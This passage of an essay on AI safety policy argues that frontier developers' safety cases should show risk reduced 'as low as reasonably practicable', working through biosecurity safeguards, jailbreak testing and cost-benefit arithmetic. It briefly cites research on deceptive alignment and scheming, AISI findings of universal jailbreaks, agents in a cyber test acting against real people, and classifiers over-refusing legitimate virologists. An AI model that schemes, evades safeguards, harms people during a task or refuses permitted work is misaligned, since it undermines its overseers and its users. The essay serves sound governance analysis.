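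That is accurate, but it covers only when a developer may stop reducing risk. *Edwards* also requires the duty holder to continue until it can show the disproportion. Feakins and his co-authors do not list the lack of this demonstration among the faults of the AI sketches, so anyone who wants to object that frontier safety cases ignore ALARP has to build most of the objection from the paper's other complaints.

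Their discussion of residual risk supplies some of the material. In a safety-critical industry, they write, developers would have to document everything they did about the risks they could not design out. The duty holder would then decide whether to accept what was left or spend more on it. They illustrate this with a model's knowledge of CBRN weapons:

1. The model picks up this knowledge from its training data. The developer cannot remove it completely, because there is too much data.
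2. The developer trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method is imperfect, so the model may need further guardrails.
3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. This reduces the risk that harmful requests still get harmful answers.

The duty holder may then accept that the second step, as a side effect, makes the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they want to hear.

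The authors offer this as a basic example, and it is more explicit about residual risk than most of the sketches, but it would not show that the risk is ALARP. The developer rejects only one measure, removing the knowledge from the training data, because it cannot remove all of it. Removing part of it might still be worth the sacrifice. The study the authors cite at this step is about filtering training data, and elsewhere they suggest altering training to limit these same capabilities. The sycophancy is a real sacrifice, but it comes from a measure the developer adopted, and nobody weighs it against the risk that measure removed.

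Feakins and colleagues give another example with the same gap. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that deliberative alignment could cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues comment that the remaining scheming may fall within the residual risk the developer accepts. Under the British test, the developer could accept that remainder only after asking what it would take to halve it.

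The paper ends with a case study in Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams an argument as a goal that branches into smaller goals, with each branch ending in evidence. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazards: CBRN capabilities, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence from published research.

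This fixes the timing problem, but the top goal is still a threshold claim, because it would remain true if the developer had skipped one cheap precaution. According to the paper, the structure provides evidence that developers have controlled certain hazards "as thoroughly as possible for deployment". Taken literally, that is a stronger claim than ALARP requires, since ALARP excuses measures whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they would remove. But the paper's explanation of the diagram covers only the controls in place and the evidence for them. It doesn't compare rejected measures with adopted ones or give any costs. A developer could therefore follow the paper's advice on timing and still leave out the further-measures claim.

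### Proportion, guards and tolerable risk

Habli and colleagues' BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") is a template for a safety argument about a whole AI system in its setting, such as a hospital ward or a ship. They want "a proportionate approach to risk reduction", partly so that developers do not unjustifiably sacrifice fairness or human autonomy for safety, which means that proportion can be a reason to reject a safeguard as well as to adopt one.

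They place the weighing in their Justice Argument. Its top claim is that benefits, tolerable residual risk and tolerable limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. To support this claim, a developer must justify its trade-offs and show that no group bears the risk without sharing in the benefit. ALARP is a narrower test. A developer could pass it while leaving all the remaining risk with one group, and could satisfy the Justice Argument without estimating the cost of any safeguard it rejected.

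One of their examples comes close to showing what such a costing would involve. An AI system learned to recommend doses of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. It recommended a sudden large change of dose in 35% of 2,160 cases, whereas clinicians had made such a change in 3%. The designers changed one of the system's inputs, added a penalty for large changes and retrained it, which reduced the figure to 8%. The authors call this much closer to what clinicians do.

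The designers could have increased the penalty's weight further, though at some point the system would presumably stop recommending sudden changes even for patients who needed them. A further-measures argument would justify stopping at 8% by the harm a heavier penalty would have done to those patients. The example instead gives a comparison with clinicians.

For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues adapt the scheme Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024. The top claim is that the model's capabilities "do not cause unacceptable outcomes". So the engineers' own template still includes the threshold claim, though with a wider ethical argument above it.

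Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) never mention ALARP in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, although they were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They cite HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*, but for the point that deciding what risk is tolerable is a social and political matter. They worry that AI companies have not said enough about which risks are tolerable, or to whom.

When engineers cannot fully trust a component, they surround it with others, such as a separate "guard" that checks its behaviour as it runs. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such methods in the company and national frameworks they examined. Those frameworks relied on adjusting the AI model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. Their complaint is close to a further-measures objection because it names something that developers could do and apparently had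 not planned to do, but it does not include the cost. Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers are guards of a sort, but they are also learned models, and Bloomfield and Rushby want guards that engineers can check to a high standard.

Their method for writing safety cases also includes a practice worth copying. Authors record the doubts they have considered and refuted, so that a reviewer with the same doubt can see the answer. An options register similarly records the risk-reduction measures that were considered and the reasons for rejecting any of them.

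### Critics with a different complaint

Few other critics name ALARP. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list it among the traditional criteria for accepting a risk and report that frontier developers rely on capability thresholds instead. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies ALARP to complex models, including neural networks, in safety-critical engineering. This suggests that the test can be applied to a neural network with a defined job, although the paper is not about frontier safety cases.

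Ryan Greenblatt, writing for the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a different objection, that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects". Greenblatt thinks developers should instead concentrate on gathering evidence and publish reports on risk. Feakins and colleagues see a similarity to their own worry about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a form to rubber-stamp. But they want to improve safety cases, while Greenblatt wants to replace them. A list of rejected measures would fit in either a safety case or a risk report.

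*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes an objection that is almost the opposite of an ALARP objection. The paper is part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which presents the pieces as their writers' own views. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the public frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or included plans to estimate any probabilities. They want developers to estimate the total risk and to halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits.

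An honest threshold claim, with a number and the reasoning behind it, would answer much of this. The rest is a cost-benefit test of the whole project, which a project can pass even if it lacks an inexpensive safety measure. One of their questions goes further. They ask what risk remains "after all available mitigations are applied", which assumes that the developer has applied every available mitigation, regardless of cost.

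Some companies already weigh whole models this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to consider risks and benefits when deciding how to release a model that falls below its "critical" threshold. The developer could conclude that a model does more good than harm without asking what one more safeguard would cost.

### Why the arguments stop at the threshold

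The best-documented reason is that governments and companies agreed to set thresholds. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 nations and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, and 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). The developers promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung quote this passage in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) and point out that it lets a company define its thresholds by a model's capabilities as well as by estimates of risk. A promise to identify intolerable risk covers only the top region of HSE's framework and does not address the middle region.

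Companies then published frameworks built on capability thresholds. Buhl and colleagues suggested that developers could use safety cases to explain how they had kept to those frameworks. A safety case written for that purpose will naturally be an argument that the model is below the thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says that new laws increasingly require such frameworks, and criticizes companies for choosing their thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification.

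The Seoul commitments spread the use of thresholds, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the practice is older. Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies with capability thresholds in 2023, and Clymer and colleagues used a 0.1% chance of catastrophe as their example two months before the summit. Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that the signatories chose the right risks. They think the commitments concentrate on malicious users of very advanced systems and neglect the damage that mediocre AI could do when millions of people rely on it.

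These documents also have no regulator overseeing them as HSE or ONR oversees British ones. Feakins and colleagues explain that engineers in other fields derive safety requirements from regulations and established standards, which frontier AI did not yet have when the paper was written. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, as part of a shift towards regulators who set goals and operators who show how they will meet them. AI developers took on the operator's role without a regulator to ask what else they could have done. It is a fairly safe inference that this is why they do not answer that question.

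The sketches' stated purpose is to explore a form of argument, which explains why they contain no cost figures, since an imaginary company has no budget. That purpose doesn't explain why they omit the ALARP branch of the argument, because a sketch could include the claim "the developer has adopted every reasonably practicable measure" and leave the evidence blank, as templates do for other claims.

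Many early arguments also relied on the model's inability to cause serious harm, which can make further safeguards unnecessary. The use of such arguments is documented, but their link to the omission of ALARP is partly inferred. This reason applies less as models become more capable, and it never applied to the sketches that assume a dangerous model and rely on controls.

Fear of liability is a plausible reason for the omission, but this is only an inference. A company that writes "we considered this safeguard and rejected it as too expensive" creates evidence for anyone who sues after an accident. None of these critics cites a developer that left out a list of rejected safeguards on legal advice. The nearest support comes from Collman and colleagues, who suspect that companies avoid an honest account of total risk because it would discourage investors and attract policymakers' attention.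 That is also a guess about motives, and it concerns total risk rather than rejected safeguards. Under the British statute, the incentive to omit the list would partly reverse, because the accused bears the burden of proof.

### The case for thresholds

A developer could reply that risk thresholds are the better tool, and Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to use them. A risk threshold concerns harm to society directly, whereas a capability is only a stand-in for it. If a company measures different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can spend its safety budget consistently across them. The company is also free to find new and cheaper ways of meeting a threshold.

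Their most persuasive reason is that a company that fixes its threshold in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. ALARP is weak on this point when there is no regulator, because the company would estimate the cost and the benefit itself and then judge whether the disproportion was gross. Koessler and colleagues report that critics have called the principle vague and blamed it for harmful risk aversion and for stifling innovation. A developer with a launch date is more likely to use that vagueness to justify too little safety than too much. The ALARP passage in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, in which a duty holder may "deploy a system regardless", is easy to misuse in this way.

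But a company can also manipulate a threshold claim by producing a low estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the unreliability of risk estimates as the main limitation of their proposal. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They say risk thresholds should inform those decisions but not determine them. The claim about further measures may be easier for an outsider to check than the threshold claim. A security expert who has never seen the company's estimate of catastrophic risk can often tell whether a particular safeguard exists and roughly what it costs.

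Civil aviation is the most impressive precedent for working to a number. American regulators say that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. Imagine a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each of which flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. Together they fly 90 million hours, so at the limit the expected number of such failures over the life of the whole fleet is:

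90,000,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.09

The engineers have to make the failure so rare that it will probably never happen to any aircraft of that type, which leaves little risk for further measures to remove. Aviation's safety record is good enough that maritime regulators used it as a benchmark for their own limits.

In addition to setting the number, the rules for civil aircraft forbid any design in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain. An engineer who calculates that one sensor will hardly ever fail must still plan for its failure. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes as an egregious example of what goes wrong otherwise, because nobody had dealt with the danger of a fault in one sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow. The single-fault rule makes engineers add protection whatever the probability of failure, much as relevant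 good practice does in Britain. Aviation shows that an industry can be very safe without weighing the cost of each safety measure, but since it also relies on the single-fault rule, it does not show that a number is enough by itself.

Other industries are weaker precedents than they appear. Koessler and colleagues found ALARP, or something like it, in Britain and in American nuclear power, American aerospace and international shipping. It usually applied to risks between two thresholds.

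Thresholds also vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite British limits for transporting dangerous substances that treat a yearly probability of 10⁻⁴ as unacceptable and 10⁻⁶ as acceptable. The corresponding Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹. The 10⁻⁷ that Buhl and colleagues used as an example for frontier AI would be well within the acceptable range under the British limits, but a hundred times the level that the Swiss limits treat as unacceptable. A developer that reports only that its model is under a threshold therefore tells the public little unless it also justifies the threshold.

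The comparison with aviation fails most seriously on evidence. Aircraft engineers can support a claimed failure probability of one in a billion because they understand how their components work and have decades of data. Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers of large AI models have to test them from the outside, by methods that give "very low confidence". Frontier developers therefore cannot yet rely on a failure probability the way aviation does.

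### Measures that become too expensive

The engineers' objection combines a complaint about timing with a complaint about missing cost comparisons. The York case study answers only one of these. The objection holds up best where the two overlap, because the cost of a measure often depends on when the developer considers it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that filtering weapons research out of the training data would cost £2 million before training and £150 million afterwards, when the developer would have to retrain the model. If the filter would remove risk worth £20 million and the disproportion factor is 3, the developer must pay up to £60 million for it. The filter is therefore compulsory before training, but afterwards the developer can refuse it and truthfully say that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

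A safety case that begins at deployment would contain only the developer's refusal of further safety measures. Even a careful options register would be misleading if the developer opened it once the cheap options were no longer available. Feakins and colleagues word their complaint differently, but this is the best reason to accept their demand for a record that starts before training.

Other parts of the objection are weaker. Departing from established engineering practice is not a fault in itself, especially when little evidence supports it. The engineers' own templates also leave out the comparison of rejected measures, so the engineers cannot claim that AI developers have ignored a ready-made template for it.

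A developer whose model is safe only because of its safeguards still has to explain why it chose those safeguards and not more, and it can do this while keeping thresholds. Koessler and colleagues note that many industries already combine thresholds with ALARP, as HSE does in its three regions. They think regulators, not companies, have the most legitimacy to set the thresholds.

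## Listing the measures a developer could take

To show that its risk is ALARP, a developer first has to say what could go wrong and how, find out what competent developers already do about that danger, and list everything further that it could do. It then sorts the list, putting measures that remove the danger ahead of those that only contain it. It compares costs and benefits only after these steps, so any measure missing from the list is never weighed.

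### The hazard and the route to harm

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* uses narrow definitions from safety engineering. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the hazard is the model's ability to give that help, and the hazardous event is a person with bad intentions getting it.

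The developer then writes out the route from the hazard to the harm, which AI researchers call a threat model. A simple version has five steps:

1. Someone who wants to cause an outbreak gains access to the model, as a customer, an employee or a thief.
2. The model gives that person useful help.
3. The person obtains materials and equipment.
4. The person makes and releases the agent.
5. The disease spreads until health authorities contain it.

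A developer can look for measures at each step of the route, and can also see where a safeguard would have no effect. For example, a classifier on the company's servers cannot stop a thief who runs a stolen copy of the model elsewhere. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), models can do harm before any public release, through misuse by staff, theft, or the system's own actions. The same paper reports that recent models have crossed their developers' capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those developers need measures for the first two steps now.

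How broadly the developer defines the hazard affects every later step. The 2024 safety case paper by Clymer and colleagues counted only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* asks whether a flaw in a model becomes hazardous only when the harm reaches that size, and who decides. A high threshold is a particular problem for ALARP because it can hide the benefit of a measure. If a developer counts only outbreaks that kill a thousand people, a measure that would prevent one with fifty deaths appears to have no benefit. It is better to define the hazard without a minimum number of deaths and consider severity when valuing each measure. No British authority has settled the matter for developers. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in how the UK governs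 AI, and the first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks.

### Good practice without a rulebook

A car maker can consult ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, to learn what its peers expect, but frontier developers have no standard as settled. Standards for managing AI risk exist, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) points out that they were designed before general-purpose models arrived and are updated too rarely to keep pace. A developer therefore has to assemble relevant good practice from several sources, none of which has the authority of HSE.

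In Britain, the nearest thing to an official view comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models. It published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) on 12 October, three weeks after the Prime Minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. AISI believes that capabilities have outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. The document sets out the practices and controls AISI considers most urgent, which it wants to inform formal technical standards later.

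AISI also writes that it is not seeking to mandate requirements. It would struggle to, since it has no legal power even to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). So its statement is not good practice in HSE's sense, but it is still good evidence of what informed people expect. A developer that does something else should be able to explain why it disagrees with an institute that has spent three years testing these models.

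The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Its chapter on safety and security gives examples of suitable mitigations: filtering training data, screening a model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse some requests, and staging access, such as by starting with vetted users. The Code also calls for a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which is a more demanding standard than "good practice" because good practice need not be the best that anyone has achieved.

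The remaining evidence is what peer developers do, which is now fairly well documented. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the research centre GovAI in August 2026, maps five practices across frontier developers: filtering data before training, further training afterwards, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. On theft, the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends combining conventional information security with practices designed for AI. But companies have adopted such measures unevenly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that by December 2025 twenty companies had promised to publish safety policies and twelve had done so.

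All of this goes out of date quickly. Before the first AI safety summit in 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* was part of an effort to get companies to publish their policies at all. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* was arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (a stage in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI expects these guidelines to change too.

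The cost of a measure can change quickly. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model. In January 2026 it reported a redesign that added about 1%. A developer that rejected classifiers as too expensive in spring 2025 might have been right at the time, but that reason might have stopped applying within a year.

Each entry in a register of good practice needs a date, a list of the developers that follow the practice, and their evidence that it works. It also needs to specify an event that will trigger a review, such as a new model or a new official statement, because an annual review is too slow.

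### When one developer goes first

If one company began vetting everyone who asks detailed questions about dangerous viruses, HSE's rule would let its rivals wait until the regulator recognised the stricter standard. The rule depends on a regulator that will eventually decide whether to recognise such a standard.

When one company adopts a measure, it shows that the measure is possible and may produce a cost figure that others can use. It doesn't show that the measure would cost every company the same. A company that runs its model on its own servers can put a classifier in front of it, but a company that publishes its model's weights can't count on users keeping the classifier in place. A company with many biologists among its customers loses more from false refusals than one that sells a coding assistant. The fairest rule is probably that once one developer adopts a measure, every other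 developer must add it to its own register and either adopt it or give its own reason for refusing. If most of its peers have adopted the measure, a developer needs a much better reason to refuse.

If good practice rests only on what peers do, the standard can fall when they all decide to do less. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the American campaign group ARI, proposes that a federal regulator set standards that reflect best practice and never fall below a level already set. This would stop developers from lowering the standard together, but it might also hold them to a safeguard after testers had shown that it barely works, which is a real danger in a field this young. HSE's approach is more flexible because it allows equally effective substitutes.

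### The order of preference

The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued for removing hazards in a 1978 article, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", which drew on the Flixborough disaster. A factory that cleans with water instead of a flammable solvent doesn't need a vapour alarm or someone who remembers to test it. Engineers therefore look first for ways to eliminate a hazard, then to make the harmful event less likely, and last to limit its consequences.

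*Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends this order for AI. It counts guardrails and restrictions on who may use a model as ways of reducing severity. For biological weapons, these measures fit better under likelihood, because they reduce the chance that anyone gets the model's help but would not make an outbreak milder.

A developer can build the list by asking, for each of the five steps on the route, what would eliminate the step, what would make it less likely and what would make it less harmful. That gives fifteen boxes to fill. Some will stay empty, but the developer should leave a box empty only after looking for a measure and finding none. The developer then adds measures that peers use, that outside testers have recommended or that published research has shown to work. It can limit the list to measures that exist or that it could build in the time available.

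For the later steps, the list includes measures outside the model. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has chapters on detecting outbreaks, tracing attacks to their source and responding to them, and also covers screening orders for synthetic DNA. An AI company doesn't run any of these measures, but it could help pay for them.

### A register for one hazard

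Filtering the training data comes closest to elimination, because a model cannot reproduce information it never learned. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by removing viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The models became worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans, but kept most of their ability on other proteins. The effect grew as the models got larger.

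The researchers then restored the lost ability by retraining the models on sequences from the missing viral families. For the largest model, this cost about $80 in computing time. An ability removed by leaving out data can evidently be restored, at least by someone with the weights and the right data.

If the developer publishes the weights, $80 is a trivial obstacle, but if it keeps them on its own servers and doesn't let strangers retrain the model, an attacker would first have to steal them. This is why a register has to value each measure by what it adds to those already in place. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) still describes stringent filtering as among the most promising safeguards for open models, because undoing it often takes far more computing than undoing safeguards added after training. Some developers have cited filtering to justify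 publishing weights, and the $80 figure weakens that argument for protein models.

Filtering can require little computing. In a 2025 experiment with language models by AISI and the research group EleutherAI, it used less than 1% of the computing used for training. The larger drawback is that the model becomes less useful to people who study viruses for good reasons.

Training a model to refuse can also be quick. The biosecurity group SecureBio describes its tests of OpenAI's latest model in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated variant refused every such request, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

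The model had refused these requests throughout when its full safeguards were on. OpenAI still repaired the weaker layer, in about a week, so that the model would refuse even if the classifiers failed. It could have argued that the finished product was already safe on this point and left the layer alone. The repair is a further measure in the British sense, and it shows how little work some of these measures take.

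Classifiers have a longer record. In 2025 Anthropic reported that testers had spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across most forbidden questions. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The revised version, with the 23.7% computing overhead, raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 redesign refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

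AISI's testers have found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model they have examined, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. But some newer models took far more time and expertise to defeat. For biological misuse, AISI put the increase in time between two generations of models at about fortyfold, from minutes to several hours. That delay would not stop a determined expert, but it might stop many amateurs, and it gives the developer longer to notice the attempt.

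The small refusal figures are averages across all ordinary traffic, very little of which concerns virology, so a classifier could turn away most legitimate virologists and barely change the average. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers only biology, using 542 questions that subject experts wrote and sorted by risk. In early November, the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, which still left more than two in five unanswered. Some of these questions are close to the boundary, and a refusal might come from the model's training as well as from a classifier. Still, a register that listed only the 0.38% or the 0.05% would badly understate the burden on biologists.

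Vetted access could recover some of that loss. SecureBio thinks verified researchers should have access to a middle tier of risky topics, while the most dangerous topics stay closed. The developer pays for identity checks, and researchers wait for approval. The benefit of restricting access also depends on what else people can use if the developer turns them away. AISI has tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biology tools from limited information, because if they can, restricting access to the original tools achieves less.

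The remaining measures concern when and how the developer releases the model. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a few customers first and watches for faults before many people can exploit them. Protecting the weights from theft keeps the other safeguards in force, and so does not publishing them, which can't be undone once it happens. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI as saying that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The same reasoning applies to their biological abilities.

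*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a forum post by annawang (2026), proposes a fixed wait before a developer may use a new model internally for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90. Training could continue in the meantime, so the wait would delay development less. The wait is only worthwhile if the developer makes use of it. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, took 18 days from first access to final report and led to changes in the model.

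AISI has taken such measures in its own work. It paused its riskiest tests after AI agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. AISI reported the incident in August and was able to resume most testing by the start of October.

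| Measure | Place in the order | Effect | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter training data | Eliminate | Weakens the model in the filtered field; about $80 of computing undid this in open protein models | Under 1% of training computing in one experiment; less help for legitimate virology |
| Train the model to refuse | Reduce likelihood | One GPT-6.2 Astra variant went from rarely refusing screening-evasion requests to always refusing them | About a week in that case; some false refusals |
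| Screen inputs and outputs with classifiers | Reduce likelihood | Over 3,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, for an early version | 23.7% more computing in 2025, about 1% in 2026; refusals that fall mainly on biologists |
| Vet users for sensitive topics | Reduce likelihood | Keeps risky topics from anonymous users | Identity checks; waiting time for researchers |
| Release in stages | Reduce likelihood | Reveals faults while few people can exploit them | Later revenue and later benefits to users |
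| Protect the weights | Reduce likelihood | Stops a thief from bypassing the other safeguards | Security spending; slower work for staff |
| Withhold the weights | Reduce likelihood | Keeps classifiers in place and allows withdrawal | Outsiders cannot run or adapt their own copies |
| Delay | Reduce likelihood | Gives time to find and repair faults; 18 days of testing did so for GPT-6.2 Astra | 10 to 90 days under one proposal |
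| Do not release | Eliminate, for public misuse | Leaves only misuse by staff, theft and the system's own actions | Everything the public would have gained from the model |
| Support DNA screening, outbreak detection and response | Reduce likelihood and limit consequences | Helps whichever model the attacker used | Money, and reliance on other organisations |

A real register would have two more columns, for the developer's decision and the reason for it, and would replace the general phrases with the developer's own figures, since only the developer knows how many biologists it serves or what a month's delay would cost. Almost everything a developer can do alone falls in the first two categories. Once an outbreak has begun, it is mostly governments and hospitals that can limit it, which is a reason to be stricter about the earlier steps.

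### Moonshot's subtraction

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI took a similar step against a different hazard, hacking, by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it was about to publish. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reported the decision amid growing fear that autonomous AI would accelerate hacking.

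Moonshot also measured the difference. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

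Few developers have published a comparison like this, with and without the safeguard, and a register needs such comparisons. The removal lowered the model's hacking score by 9.5 percentage points, raising the share of tasks it failed from 9.5% to 19%. But the score was still almost 48 points higher than its predecessor's, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase that would otherwise have happened.

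A likely reason is that much of the skill comes from general coding ability, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Moonshot also made K3.1 Pro by further training an existing model (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which already had some of the skill. Removing a hazard from a chemical plant is similarly difficult once the plant has been built.

Moonshot said it aimed not to push the limits of what freely available models can do. On these figures it succeeded, because the released model scores below DeepSeek's, and the version without the removal would have scored above it. This shows only that the model stayed below a threshold set by a rival's model. It leaves open whether removing more material would have brought the score down to 70%, and how much less useful the model would have become. To answer, Moonshot would need the coding scores of both versions. The released model scored 65.7% on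 a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so it was clearly still useful, but that score alone doesn't show how much the removal reduced its coding ability.

The register would also have to cover the alternatives. British and American government testers had found that the previous model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Refusal training was therefore an obvious candidate for improvement, even though users can often strip it out of an open model. Moonshot could also have kept the weights private, or offered the model only through its own service for some months before publishing them. It did start with its own service, but planned to publish the weights within two weeks. A further-measures argument would list the rejected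 options alongside any good reasons for preferring openness, such as the benefit to researchers and to companies that cannot send their data to Moonshot.

### How lists go wrong

Teams often leave out measures they don't control. A safety team can change a classifier but may have no say over the launch date, so its register may list several kinds of classifier but not a delayed launch. Measures outside the company get left out in the same way, as society-wide defences were from the 2025 misuse sketch by Clymer and colleagues. Going back over the route to harm helps, because a step with no measures listed beside it is easy to see.

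The list should include measures the developer rejects, some of them expensive, because an ALARP argument depends on showing why further measures were not reasonably practicable. A developer that lists eight inexpensive safeguards and adopts them all has not shown this, so its list looks stronger than it is. The list should also include not releasing the model, even when the developer is certain to reject that option, because explaining what the public would lose requires the developer to say what the model is for.

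A developer can also list a measure in a form so burdensome that it is easy to reject. Identity checks for every user, for example, would be slow and unpopular. Checking only the small number of people who ask about SecureBio's middle tier of topics would be far less burdensome and might keep most of the benefit. A reviewer who sees only the broad version on the register should ask for the narrower one.

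The worst fault is writing the register after deciding to release the model, which is hard to detect from the register itself. By then, the developer already knows which measures it has to reject. It will also judge measures by what they cost at that stage, which rules out some, such as data filtering, that were affordable before training.

Recording dates is the best protection against a register written after the fact. The developer should open the register before training, keep every version, and record when each option was added and when someone decided on it. The testing of GPT-6.2 Astra left a similar dated record, with a fault reported on 30 October, new versions a week later and a release on 17 November. A reviewer can check such a sequence against emails and test logs, and can also ask whether any entry changed the model or its release date. If none did over several releases, the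 register probably had no part in the decisions.

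## Weighing the cost of a measure against the risk it removes

After listing the measures it could take, a developer has to decide which it may refuse. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for nuclear inspectors, reduces this decision to two questions: what more could the duty holder do, and why shouldn't it? The duty holder answers mostly with reasoned argument. For a severe or unfamiliar hazard, it can support the argument with a cost-benefit analysis, which expresses the risk and the sacrifice in pounds so that it can compare them.

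### The calculation

The benefit of a measure is the money value of the harm it prevents in an average year:

benefit = reduction in yearly probability × expected deaths × value of preventing a fatality

Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the accident would kill 50 people. The safeguard prevents 0.01 deaths a year on average. At £2 million per death prevented, that is worth £20,000 a year.

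The duty holder then divides the yearly cost by the benefit. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), which summarises HSE's view for the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association, gives the condition for refusing a measure:

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

If the safeguard costs £50,000 a year, the ratio is 2.5. The duty holder may refuse it if the factor is 2 but must adopt it if the factor is 3.

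Accidents vary in severity. In UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), the analyst multiplies the frequency of each kind of pipeline failure by the casualties it would cause, adds up the results, and repeats the calculation with the measure in place. The difference is the number of casualties the measure prevents each year. This version also works for measures that make an accident less deadly but no less likely.

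The value of preventing a fatality is what a small reduction in many people's risk is worth, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to lower their own yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die.

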